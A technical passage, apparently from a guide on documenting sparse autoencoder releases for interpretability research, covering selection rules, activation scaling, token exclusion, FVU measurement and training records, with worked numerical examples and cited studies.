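The smallest kept activation is 0.8 in the batch of A and B and 0.7 in the batch of two Bs, so θ is their mean, 0.75. Token A now always keeps 2.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and token B always keeps 0.8. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the same switch to a global threshold.

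The fixed threshold doesn't always keep the same latents as the training rule. In the batch of two Bs, each copy kept two latents, but with θ = 0.75 each keeps one. L0 at inference can therefore differ from k, and the difference may grow on text unlike the batches that produced θ. The card should give k, θ, and the L0 measured with θ in place. It should state the value of θ even if it describes how the developer estimated it, because methods vary. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, derives θ from statistics collected during training.

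SAELens saves a trained BatchTopK dictionary as a JumpReLU dictionary. A paper may therefore describe the dictionary as BatchTopK while the settings file lists JumpReLU, and both can be correct. Separate card entries for the training rule and the inference rule prevent confusion. Without separate entries, a reviewer might read "BatchTopK, k = 2" and load the file as TopK. In the example, A would then lose the latent with score 0.9 and B would gain the one with score 0.7, while L0 stayed at 2.

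### Gated dictionaries

A gated dictionary computes two scores for each latent. One decides whether the latent is active and the other gives its value:

g = W_gate x + b_gate

m = W_mag x + b_mag

f_i = m_i if g_i > 0 and m_i > 0, otherwise 0

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) introduced the gated architecture. The release needs the weights and biases for both the gate and the magnitude part. A loader that uses only the magnitude part applies a ReLU, so latents that the gate should have turned off will appear active.

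Usually the two matrices share their weights, so that each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate multiplied by a positive number s_i. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that such a dictionary is equivalent to a JumpReLU dictionary. The gate opens when the shared product is above −b_gate, and the JumpReLU threshold is the magnitude at that point, b_mag − s_i × b_gate, or zero if that is negative. If s_i = 2, b_gate = −0.4 and b_mag = 0.1, the gate opens when the product passes 0.4, so the threshold is 2 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9. A releaser can do this conversion once and publish a JumpReLU file, if the card mentions the conversion.

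### Matryoshka training and nested widths

Matryoshka training, named after nested Russian dolls, trains several dictionaries of increasing size inside one. The smallest consists of the first m_1 latents, the next of the first m_2, and so on up to the full width. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) combines it with BatchTopK and gives the loss as a sum over the nested sizes:

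L(x) = Σ_j ‖x − (W_dec[1:m_j] f(x)[1:m_j] + b_dec)‖² + an auxiliary term

The notation 1:m_j means the first m_j latents. Because these have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones, training pushes them towards general concepts and leaves more specific concepts to the later latents.

The nested widths matter to anyone who uses only part of the dictionary. Someone who runs all of it can ignore them, because the arrays and the selection rule are the same as without Matryoshka training. *Position* (2025), which argues that dictionaries should recover the same features consistently, mentions using a smaller inner dictionary to save computation. McDougall and colleagues used the first latents of several single-layer SAEs as the starting point for multi-layer dictionaries. If the nested widths were 2,048 and 16,384, a user who kept the first 5,000 latents would have a dictionary that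 training had never scored on its own. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests both fixed widths and widths drawn at random for each batch. If the widths were random, the card should give their distribution. A releaser must also keep the latents in their trained order, since sorting them or deleting unused ones changes which latents are in each inner dictionary.

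Which latents are active in an inner dictionary also depends on whether TopK selects from the full dictionary or only the inner one. Suppose four latents have scores 0.9, 0.4, 2.0 and 1.1, k is 2, and the inner dictionary is the first two. Selecting from all four keeps the third and fourth, so the inner dictionary has no active latents. Selecting from the first two keeps both. The loss above takes f(x) from the full dictionary, so training used the first method, but a user who cuts the file down to the inner dictionary and then applies TopK gets the second. With a fixed threshold, the two methods agree.

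Nested training doesn't make latent numbers comparable between dictionaries, either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that nested training doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Biases, decoder norms and tied weights

Many dictionaries subtract a bias from the activation before encoding it:

z = W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc

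b_pre is often the decoder bias, as in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* and in EleutherAI's library for its Pythia dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues also subtract it during training, but they fold it into the encoder bias afterwards, so subtracting it again would be a mistake. The card should state whether users need to subtract it. If the small dictionary from the first section has a decoder bias of (1, 0) and the input is (3, 2), subtracting the bias gives a first latent of 1.5 and a reconstruction of (2.5, 1.5). Without the subtraction, the latent is 2.5 and the reconstruction is (3.5, 1.5). The squared error is 0.5 in both cases, so the error alone wouldn't reveal the mistake on this token.

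The length of each decoder column matters because a latent's value has no fixed scale. Halving a latent's value and doubling the length of its column leaves its contribution to the reconstruction unchanged. *Llama Scope* and *Gemma Scope 2* both set the columns to length 1 throughout training. If a dictionary's columns have other lengths, a user may want to rescale them to length 1 to compare latents. This is safe with JumpReLU if the user multiplies the latent's encoder weights, encoder bias and threshold by the old column length, but with TopK it can change which latents are selected. Suppose the first three latents on token A have column lengths 1, 1 and 2. After rescaling, their scores are 2.0, 1.1 and 1.8, so TopK with k = 2 selects the first and third instead of the first and second.

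Some developers tie the weights, making the decoder the transpose of the encoder. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does this with TopK, which halves the number of trainable parameters. Such a release may contain only one matrix, so the card has to explain how to get the other. McDougall and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder but then train the two separately. Anyone who rebuilt that decoder from the encoder would get the wrong reconstruction, even though the latents would be correct.

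### Skip connections and several layers

A skip transcoder adds a term to the decoder's output:

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders with and without the W_skip term, so the card or file name has to distinguish them. A loader that leaves out W_skip still computes the right latents, so a reviewer who checks only the latents won't notice that the prediction is wrong.

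The skip term also limits what an audit can conclude, because the latents don't have to represent the part of the MLP's output that W_skip reproduces. Even if an auditor finds no latent for a concept, the MLP may still pass on information about it in that part of the output.

For a dictionary that reads several layers, the card should list the inputs and outputs in order. The Gemma Scope 2 crosscoder for Gemma 3 4B covers the residual stream at layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. Each latent reads from one of these layers and can write only to that layer and later ones, so a latent that reads layer 17 contributes to the reconstructions at 17, 22 and 29. The card should also state which layer each latent reads. The order matters because all four vectors have the same width, so code that stacks them in the wrong order will run without an error.

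In the collection's cross-layer transcoders that have skip connections, each connection goes from a layer's MLP input to the same layer's MLP output. The card for any multi-layer dictionary also needs to specify whether L0, or k, counts latents per layer or in total.

### How close unselected latents are to the cutoff

A reviewer who gets every structural detail right may still compute encoder scores that differ slightly from the developer's because of the number format, hardware or library version. Under TopK, a slight difference can replace one active latent with another.

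*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, by Karl Li of Columbia University, measured how easily the selection of active latents changes. Li took five pairs of public TopK dictionaries for small Pythia models, each pair covering two consecutive layers. At 512 positions in held-out text, he set each active latent in the earlier layer to zero, one at a time, and recomputed the next layer's activation exactly. Zeroing a latent changed which latents the later dictionary selected in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair. Reducing a latent by a tenth changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases.

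Some unselected latents have scores very close to the cutoff, which is the lowest score among the selected latents. Before any intervention, the median distance from the cutoff to the nearest unselected score was between 0.008 and 0.018, in the units of the residual stream. These dictionaries select 16 or 32 latents out of 32,768, so it's not surprising that the next-highest score is close to the cutoff.

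Li also proves that the same latents stay selected if at least k scores are positive and every score changes by less than the cutoff and by less than half the gap between the cutoff and the next score. On token A with k = 2, the cutoff is 1.1 and the next score is 0.9, so changes below 0.1 don't alter the selection. If these scores each move by 0.11, to 0.99 and 1.01, the second latent's activation falls from 1.1 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 1.01. On token B the gap is 0.5, so changes below 0.25 don't alter the selection.

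With ReLU, a latent that switches on starts from near zero, so the effect is much smaller. In the one ReLU pair that Li tested, setting a latent to zero switched some later latent on or off in 69% of cases, but the latents that switched accounted for only 5% of the squared change in all latent values. In the TopK pairs, latents that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of that change. The ReLU pair also differed in library and training budget, but the jump at the cutoff follows from the TopK formula.

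These results imply that two correct installations can select different TopK latents if their scores differ by more than half the gap. They don't show how often this happens. Removing a latent is usually a much larger change than a rounding difference, and Li made these measurements in double precision without varying the environment. He also didn't test JumpReLU dictionaries, or BatchTopK dictionaries with a fixed threshold. Their latents can also jump at the threshold, but each depends only on its own score and doesn't have to displace another.

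Elsewhere in the study, Li provides some more direct evidence by recomputing prediction errors for the next layer's latents and comparing them with the saved values. The medians matched, but in all four comparisons the errors for some interventions, at most 0.28%, differed by more than 0.002. Li doesn't say whether changed selections caused these differences.

The set of selected latents can also change without changing the model's answer. In a subject–verb agreement test on one pair, the newly selected latents accounted for only 0.08 of an intervention's effect on the model's preference for the correct verb.

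For a claim that depends on one latent, the releaser can make such disagreements easy to diagnose by publishing the encoder scores for an example, including the cutoff and the highest unselected score. If a reviewer's scores closely match the published ones and the selections differ only in a latent near the cutoff, a small numerical difference is a plausible explanation. If the scores are far apart, the error came before the selection step, in the model, the activation or the encoder.

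## Recording how activations are scaled and which tokens are left out

A reviewer who loads the right model, reads the right vector and applies the right selection rule can still get the wrong encoder scores if the dictionary takes input on a different scale. Developers often rescale activations before training, and many leave out some tokens, such as the first one in each text. Neither choice is visible in the weight arrays, so the release card has to record both.

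### Ways of scaling an activation

The length (norm) of an activation can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, as Lieberum and colleagues note for Gemma 2. An activation ten times as long gives squared errors about a hundred times as large, so a sparsity penalty that works at one layer would be far too weak at another. Rescaling lets a developer use the same settings everywhere. The common schemes for an activation x with n coordinates are:

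| Scheme | Input to the encoder | What a user needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | x | a statement that there is no scaling |
| Fixed scalar | x / c, with the same c for every token | c, or weights that already account for it |
| Per-token rescaling | x divided by its own norm, sometimes times √n | the formula, and each token's norm to undo it |
| Per-token centring and normalizing | x minus the mean of its coordinates, divided by the norm or standard deviation of the result | the formula, and each token's mean and norm to undo it |

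In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues scale activations by a fixed scalar c, chosen so that the scaled activations have a mean squared norm of 1. Dictionaries that cover several layers use a separate c for each layer. A transcoder needs a scaling rule for its target as well as its input. For the transcoders in the first Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues divided both by √n, because RMSNorm had already given every input a norm of √n. In Gemma 2 2B, n is 2,304, so √n is 48.

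The SAELens setting `normalize_activations` has four main values. `none` leaves activations unchanged, and `expected_average_only_in` estimates one scalar that brings their average norm to √n. The other two work on each token separately. `constant_norm_rescale` gives every activation a norm of √n, while `layer_norm` subtracts the mean of the activation's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation.

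A phrase such as "we normalized the activations" could describe any of these except `none`. Even "a fixed scalar" doesn't specify the scalar's value, which could be based on the mean norm or the root of the mean squared norm. For two activations with norms 30 and 50, the first is 40 and the second is about 41.2. The target could also be 1 or √n. The card should therefore give the value of c and the formula used to compute it.

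### Folding a fixed scalar into the weights

A releaser can spare users the scaling step by folding c into the weights. Lieberum and colleagues derive the result for JumpReLU. Their dictionaries also subtract the decoder bias before encoding, so in training they compute

f = JumpReLU_θ(W_enc (x / c − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = c (W_dec f + b_dec)

Multiplying the encoder score by c gives

W_enc x + c (b_enc − W_enc b_dec)

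Since c is positive, the original score is above θ exactly when the new one is above cθ. The matrices W_enc and W_dec therefore stay as they are, and the other parameters become

b_enc′ = c (b_enc − W_enc b_dec)

b_dec′ = c b_dec

θ′ = c θ

Each latent is now c times as large, which replaces the multiplication by c in the decoder. Users can feed in the raw activation and get a reconstruction in the same units.

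If x = (30, 40) and c = 50, the scaled activation is (0.6, 0.8). The dictionary has two latents with encoder rows (1, 0) and (0.2, 0). Each has an encoder bias of −0.1 and a threshold of 0.3, and the decoder bias is zero. Folding changes each encoder bias to −5 and each threshold to 15.

| Input | Weights | Scores | Threshold | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scaled | original | 0.5 and 0.02 | 0.3 | first |
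| raw | folded | 25 and 1 | 15 | first |
| raw | original | 29.9 and 5.9 | 0.3 | both |
| scaled | folded | −4.4 and −4.88 | 15 | none |
| raw | folded biases, original threshold | 25 and 1 | 0.3 | both |

The top two rows are correct. In the third, the user forgot to scale, and the second latent fires when it shouldn't. In the fourth, the user scaled the input to a dictionary that didn't need it, and nothing fires. The last row shows a conversion mistake by the releaser. The card should state whether the published weights are folded, because folded and unfolded files contain the same arrays in the same shapes.

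If the decoder bias were (0.1, 0), the folded encoder biases would be 50 × (−0.1 − 0.1) = −10 for the first latent and 50 × (−0.1 − 0.02) = −6 for the second. The scores would be 20 and 0.

TopK has no threshold to fold, and multiplying every score by c doesn't change their order. But scaling mistakes are harder to notice because L0 stays at k whatever the scale. Suppose k = 1 and the two encoder biases are −0.5 and 0.1. On the scaled input, the scores are 0.1 and 0.22, so TopK selects the second latent. On the raw input, with the same biases, the scores are 29.5 and 6.1, so it selects the first.

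The releaser can instead fold c by dividing W_enc by c and multiplying W_dec and b_dec by c, leaving the thresholds unchanged. The reconstruction is the same, but the latent in the example has the value 0.5 instead of 25. An auditor who reads that a latent "exceeds 10 on deceptive text", or reads the strength of a steering intervention, needs to know which version the number comes from.

For a tuned version of the dictionary's model, the original c is a better default than a newly computed one. Lieberum and colleagues rescaled the activations of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B to the base model's average norm. This lowered L0 and made reconstruction at a given L0 very slightly worse.

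### Scaling that can't be folded

Per-token scaling can't be folded into the dictionary's weights as a constant, because the scale varies from token to token. OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries subtract the mean of an activation's coordinates, divide the result by its norm, and then subtract the decoder bias. For the activation (6, 6, 4, 4), the mean is 5. Subtracting it leaves (1, 1, −1, −1), which has norm 2, so the normalized vector is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). The activation (60, 60, 40, 40) gives the same normalized vector. Before the dictionary's output can go back into the model, it has to be multiplied by the norm (2 for the first activation, 20 for the second), and the mean (5 or 50) has to be added to each coordinate.

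The loading code therefore has to save two numbers per token. Users need them to measure delta loss, but not to see which latents fire. The card should also state whether the FVU is computed on normalized or original vectors. In normalized space every token counts about equally, but in the original space a token with ten times the norm counts about a hundred times as much.

### Massive activations and the first token

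In most language models, a few tokens have activations far larger than the rest. These massive activations are concentrated in a few coordinates and often occur at the first token. Researchers connect them to attention sinks, tokens that receive much of the model's attention but carry little information. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so when no earlier token is relevant, most of the weight can go to the sink.

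Many tokenizers put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the start of every text. Because a language model reads from left to right, this token's activation is the same whatever text follows. Lieberum and colleagues excluded BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens when training their dictionaries. They also excluded the fixed markers that open the user's turn when training dictionaries on the instruction-tuned model, because the activations at these markers have much larger norms and are identical in every document.

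Leaving out BOS doesn't always remove the problem. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan measured how far massive activations dominate the residual stream, using the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most. Massive activations in a model tend to point the same way, so PC1 lines up with them. The table gives PC1's share of the variance, in percent, at the middle layer on texts of up to 128 tokens.

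| Model | All tokens | First position left out | Special tokens left out too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without BOS | 98.2 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B without BOS | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

Leaving out the first position is enough to deal with GPT-2's large activations. GPT-2's tokenizer doesn't add a BOS token by default, so a rule that excluded only special tokens would have kept the ordinary token at that position. For Gemma 2 2B, leaving out position zero changed little, but leaving out special tokens removed most of the effect. Neither rule works for Pythia-160M or Qwen-2.5-7B, whose large activations also occur elsewhere. Because excluding the first token and excluding BOS can give different results, the card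 should list both the positions and the token IDs that were excluded.

The documentation should also say whether the releaser added a BOS token. On Llama 3.1 8B, the first principal component has either 3% or 91% of the variance under the same exclusion rule, depending on whether the token was added. TransformerLens adds it by default, even for GPT-2, so two reviewers with the same text and weights can get different activations.

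Models depend on massive activations. When Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's coordinate along the first principal component with its average, the prediction loss of Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 2.58 to 8.44, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 2.60 to 4.61. A dictionary trained without massive activations may reconstruct them badly, and inserting its output at those tokens can make the model's predictions worse.

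### How a good FVU can hide a large error

If nearly all the variance lies along PC1, a dictionary can get a good FVU by reconstructing that one direction and missing much of the rest. Delisle and Tan therefore split the measure in two. Let w₁ be PC1's share of the variance, and let content FVU be the FVU after removing the PC1 direction from both the error and the activations. Then

FVU_total = w₁ FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) FVU_content

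When the dictionary reconstructs PC1 almost exactly, the first term is close to zero, which leaves

FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

With w₁ = 0.99, for example, a total FVU of 0.003 means a content FVU of about 0.3.

To test this, they trained dictionaries on ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama 3.1 70B. Each dictionary read the residual stream after the middle block, used TopK with k = 64, and had four times as many latents as the activation has coordinates. The training data were 5 million tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in entries of at most 128 tokens. They usually trained five dictionaries per model with different seeds, and fewer for some of the larger models. On separate test text, the formula matched the measured ratio to within 0.2%:

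| Model | w₁ | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.217 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.010 | 0.149 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 30.6 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 31.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.00037 | 0.330 | 891.5 |

Judged by total FVU, the Qwen dictionary is by far the best of the five. Judged by content FVU, it is the worst.

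The size of the effect depends on the layer as well as the model. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last layer. A collection that covers every layer can therefore show a trend in FVU that comes mostly from the massive activations.

### Important latents that change with the seed

Auditors often look for important latents by setting each latent to zero in the reconstruction and measuring how much the model's loss rises. Delisle and Tan ranked latents this way and checked whether the top 50 had a counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in a dictionary trained from another seed. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models, 4–13% of the top 50 had a counterpart, compared with 47–63% of all latents. In the two Gemma 2 models, where the first principal component (PC1) is less dominant, 87% and 92% of the top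 50 had one, compared with 58% of all latents.

Their explanation is that a TopK dictionary can reconstruct PC1 in many equally good ways. Suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0) and an activation is (12, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0) and value 12 reconstructs it exactly. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with value 10, also reconstruct it exactly, because (6, 8) + (6, −8) = (12, 0). Training with another seed may produce (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with value 7.5. Setting the first latent of the first pair to zero leaves (6, −8), which is wrong along PC1 and also has a second coordinate of −8 that the missing latent used to cancel. This large error makes the latent look very important, even though its direction is an arbitrary result of training.

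Delisle and Tan call such latents tiles. Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the latents in use. To check the role of cancellation, they removed only the part of each top-50 latent's contribution that lies outside PC1. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this reproduced 88–100% of the rise in loss.

They also tried a penalty on the sum of latent values, which penalizes the tiles heavily. In the example, the penalty is 12 for the single aligned latent and 20 for the first pair. On GPT-2, adding the penalty raised the share of top-50 latents with a counterpart from 6.4% to 94.9%, and changed L0 and content FVU by less than 1%. In a comparison of selection rules on eight models, ReLU dictionaries with such a penalty scored 95% or more on every model, whereas TopK, BatchTopK and a version of JumpReLU all had the problem in models with a dominant PC1.

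The result depends partly on how latents are ablated. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's positive values with other positive values of the same latent instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents had a counterpart without any change to training. On Pythia-1.4B, the same method gave only 27.5%. Zeroing a latent therefore exaggerates the instability, but on some models it isn't the only cause. The dictionaries were also small and were trained on 5 million tokens each, while public ones are often trained on billions.

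The easiest remedy for someone auditing an existing dictionary is to exclude tokens or latents from the ranking. On GPT-2, leaving the first position out of the loss raised the share of top-ranked latents with a counterpart from 5.5% to 70%, without retraining the dictionaries. An auditor can also skip every latent whose direction has a squared cosine of 0.01 or more with PC1. This removed at most 4% of latents, and the share with a counterpart was then between 77.5% and 96% across the models tested. A claim that "latent 412 is among the most important" is therefore hard to check without a list of the tokens used for the ranking.

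A developer training a new dictionary can remove PC1 from the input and add it back to the output, which Delisle and Tan call bypass. In the models with the problem, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents then had a counterpart, and content FVU fell by up to 33.9%. Bypass did not make most latents more reproducible, since the share with a counterpart across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%. A release that uses bypass also has to include the PC1 vector and the mean of the training activations, because a loader that doesn't add PC1 back will return the right latents but a badly wrong reconstruction.

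### Public dictionaries under both measures

Delisle and Tan also scored public dictionaries on WikiText-103, using contexts of 128 tokens for all but the Pythia result below, which used 2,049. They left out start, end and padding tokens for the Gemma and Llama collections, and compared normalized vectors for the OpenAI collection.

| Collection | Median ratio of content to total FVU |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries | 1.02 to 1.05 |
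| EleutherAI's Pythia-160M dictionary, 2,049-token contexts | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | 98.8 |

Preprocessing explains part of the spread. For the same GPT-2 dictionary, the ratio is 1.03 in normalized space and 10.9 in the original space, so anyone comparing two releases by their published FVU needs to know which space each one used. Context length also affects the ratio, which for the Pythia dictionary is 8.07 instead of 1.49 with 128 tokens.

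The Gemma Scope 2 figure comes from twelve dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B, so it may not hold for the larger models. One of them, at layer 13, had a total FVU of 0.124 and a content FVU of 0.274. A Llama Scope dictionary at layer 16 had a total FVU of 0.371 and a content FVU of 0.378. The Gemma dictionary's error is a third of the Llama dictionary's when measured by total FVU, but nearly three quarters when measured by content FVU. The Gemma dictionary also used about twice as many latents per token, which may explain part of the remaining gap. The ratio of 2.1 appeared with special tokens already excluded, so an exclusion list alone doesn't make FVU comparable across models.

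### The missing threshold in Qwen-Scope

Some developers drop every activation whose norm is above a cutoff instead of listing tokens to leave out. The Qwen team used such a filter for *Qwen-Scope* to keep training stable. They write that these outliers occur most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a sequence, but they do not give the cutoff.

Delisle and Tan tried to work around this with cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. They tested six dictionaries for Qwen3-8B-Base, at layers 7, 18 and 30. For k = 50, the total FVU was:

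| Layer | All tokens | Cutoff 5× | Cutoff 10× | Cutoff 20× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.02 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 18 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

A reviewer who scored every token at layer 7 would get an FVU of 1.02, which is worse than always returning the mean, and would reasonably conclude that the loading code or the file was broken. Removing 0.8% of the tokens lowers the FVU to 0.24. That share is about one token in 128, so with 128-token contexts the filter removes roughly one activation per sequence, which fits the Qwen team's remark about first tokens.

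At layer 18, the filter makes the score worse. A simple example shows how filtering can make the score either worse or better. Suppose 992 ordinary tokens each have a squared distance of 1 from a fixed mean, and 8 outliers each have 10,000. The dictionary misses 24% of the variance of the ordinary tokens, so its squared error on them is about 238. If it reconstructs the outliers perfectly, FVU on all tokens is 238 / 80,992, or 0.003. If it misses half of the outliers' variance, FVU is 40,238 / 80,992, or 0.50. With the outliers removed, FVU is 0.24 in both cases.

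At layer 30, a reviewer could report 0.28 or 0.07 for the same dictionary, depending on which of two equally sensible cutoffs they used. The largest activations there have norms between 10 and 20 times the median, so a cutoff of 10 times the median removes them and a cutoff of 20 times removes nothing.

At layer 7, w₁ is 99.71%, so the 1 / (1 − w₁) rule predicts a ratio of about 345 between content and total FVU, but the measured ratio is 175. About half of the total error must therefore lie along PC1, so the dictionary reconstructs the massive activations badly. At layer 30, the measured ratio of 3.99 fits the rule almost exactly, and the dictionary reconstructs PC1 well. The layers may differ because the Qwen team's cutoff removed the outliers from training at layer 7 but not at layer 30. An outsider can't confirm this without knowing the cutoff.

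A correctly loaded dictionary with a norm filter can be expected to have a high FVU on all tokens. Delisle and Tan trained their own dictionaries on GPT-2 with and without a filter at ten times the median norm. On tokens below the cutoff, the two had similar FVUs of 0.093 and 0.094. On all tokens, the filtered dictionary had an FVU of 3.53, and inserting its output into the model gave a loss of 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the unfiltered one. Users of such a dictionary should keep the model's own activation wherever the norm is above the cutoff, which again requires knowing the cutoff.

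If the releaser filtered activations by norm, the card should list the numerical cutoff for each layer. If the cutoff was computed as a multiple of the median, the card should also specify which data the median came from and whether the norm was taken before or after subtracting the mean. It should list the share of activations removed, so that a reviewer who removes 0.8% instead of the listed 0.05% can tell that their filter or text differs from the releaser's. It should also state whether the published scores use the same filter.

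### Context length

Context length, the number of tokens the model reads at once, determines how common first tokens are. If the releaser cuts 100,000 tokens of text into chunks of 128, about 781 of them are in first position, compared with about 195 for chunks of 512. Massive activations at first positions therefore contribute less to the variance when the chunks are longer.

Delisle and Tan show the effect with EleutherAI's dictionary for layer 6 of Pythia-160M, which has 32,768 latents and k = 32. They used 100,000 tokens for each run over all positions:

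| Context | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 87.6% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 512 tokens | 66.6% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 2,049 tokens, packed | 33.0% | 0.119 | 0.178 |

Total FVU rises by a factor of five from the first row to the last, although the weights are the same. The longest run also joins several texts into one context with separator tokens between them, so only the 128-token and 512-token runs differ in length alone. Between those two runs, total FVU rises by a factor of 2.6, while content FVU falls by 3%.

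Without the first position, the runs still give different results, 0.040 for 128 tokens and 0.086 for 512, because Pythia-160M also has large activations at other positions. A reviewer therefore has to use the same context length as the releaser, even if both exclude the same tokens.

Reconstruction error also varies with position for ordinary tokens. Lieberum and colleagues masked out special tokens and measured the error at each position for three dictionaries on the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The error was close to zero at the start of a text and rose quickly over the first few tokens. It was almost flat after 100 tokens for the attention dictionary but levelled off more gradually for the residual stream. Short contexts contain a larger share of these low-error early positions.

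The card should give the context length for training and for evaluation separately, and specify whether each context holds one text or several. With an entry such as "128-token chunks, no BOS token, all positions included" for the Pythia dictionary, a reviewer would know to expect an FVU near 0.024. If they got 0.063, they would check their chunk length before suspecting the weights.

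## Recording training data, token counts, hyperparameters and seeds

A reviewer needs a dictionary's training record to find test text that the dictionary hasn't seen, judge whether it was trained on enough data, and retrain it.

### What a complete record holds

This is a record for an invented run on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages:

```
dataset:           HuggingFaceFW/fineweb-edu, <40-character commit hash>
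subset:            sample-10BT
documents:         0 to 999,999 in stored order; the rest held out
context:           1,024 tokens, documents packed with a separator token
text tokens read:  999,999,488
activations kept:  999,022,926 (first position of each context dropped)
activations seen:  999,022,592 (one pass)
shuffling:         buffer of 262,144 activations, refilled at half empty
batch size:        4,096 activations in total
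steps:             243,902
optimizer:         Adam, betas 0.9 and 0.999, epsilon 1e-8
learning rate:     1e-4, linear warmup over 1,000 steps, then constant
sparsity:          TopK, k = 64 from the first step
auxiliary loss:    weight 1/32, latents silent for 10,000,000 activations
seeds:             initialization 0, data order 1
code:              <repository>, <40-character commit hash>
```

Like a model, a dataset needs a commit hash because its owners can change it, in this case by adding or removing documents. The record should name both the dataset and the subset, since FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of it, both have a subset called `sample-10BT`. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used the FineWeb subset for training. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*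 (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the FineWeb-Edu subset for Qwen3-Instruct SAE, a set of dictionaries for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

He and colleagues used 90% of the subset for training and kept 10%, about 1 billion tokens, for evaluation. Their description doesn't identify which documents are in each part, so a reviewer who picked documents at random from the subset would get training text about nine times out of ten. The invented record avoids this by listing document numbers.

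The invented record also gives three counts where many cards would give only "1 billion tokens": tokens read by the model, activations kept, and activations used in training. The model read 976,562 contexts of 1,024 tokens each. Dropping the first position of each context left 1,023 activations per context, and training used as many full batches as these could fill. The three counts are nearly equal here, but they can differ widely. Ten passes over 100 million activations and one pass over a billion could both be reported as "1 billion", although the single pass covers ten times as much text.

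Neighbouring tokens in a document have similar activations, so a batch taken from a single document would be a poor sample of the data. Developers therefore shuffle activations from many documents together before forming batches. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations in buckets of about a million. They suspect that a perfect shuffle wouldn't have helped much, but they didn't test this systematically.

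Even a complete description of the shuffle may not determine the order of a dictionary's training data. For Gemma Scope, several training jobs read from shared servers that kept replacing old batches with new ones. A job that fell behind could miss batches and pick them up when the servers went through the dataset again. Lieberum and colleagues accepted that jobs would not all receive the same data in the same order, because the system was much more efficient. To retrain one of these dictionaries exactly, even someone with Google's data would need a log of the batches its job received.

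### Batch size, schedules and auxiliary losses

Developers usually describe schedules in steps, but the number of activations in a step depends on the batch size. Gemma Scope (Lieberum et al.) used batches of 4,096 activations and raised the sparsity penalty from zero to full strength over 10,000 steps. Qwen3-Instruct SAE (He et al.) used batches of 20,480 and did so over 2,000 steps. Both warmups therefore lasted 40,960,000 activations. The learning-rate warmups both took 1,000 steps, but that was 4.1 million activations for Gemma Scope and 20.5 million for Qwen3-Instruct SAE.

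The batch size can be ambiguous when training runs on several devices. A batch of 4,096 on each of eight devices is a total batch of 32,768, so the card should label the batch size as per-device or total.

Many TopK dictionaries use an auxiliary loss to help dead latents, which are latents that have stopped firing. The usual version trains dead latents to reconstruct the part of the activation that the active latents missed. The record should include the weight of this loss and the rule for calling a latent dead. In Gerasimov and colleagues' code, a latent is dead if it hasn't fired for more than 20 batches of 8,192 activations, or about 164,000 activations. A latent that fired independently on each token, with a probability of 1 in 200,000, would meet this definition about 44% of the time. With a limit of 10 million activations, the same latent would almost never count as dead.

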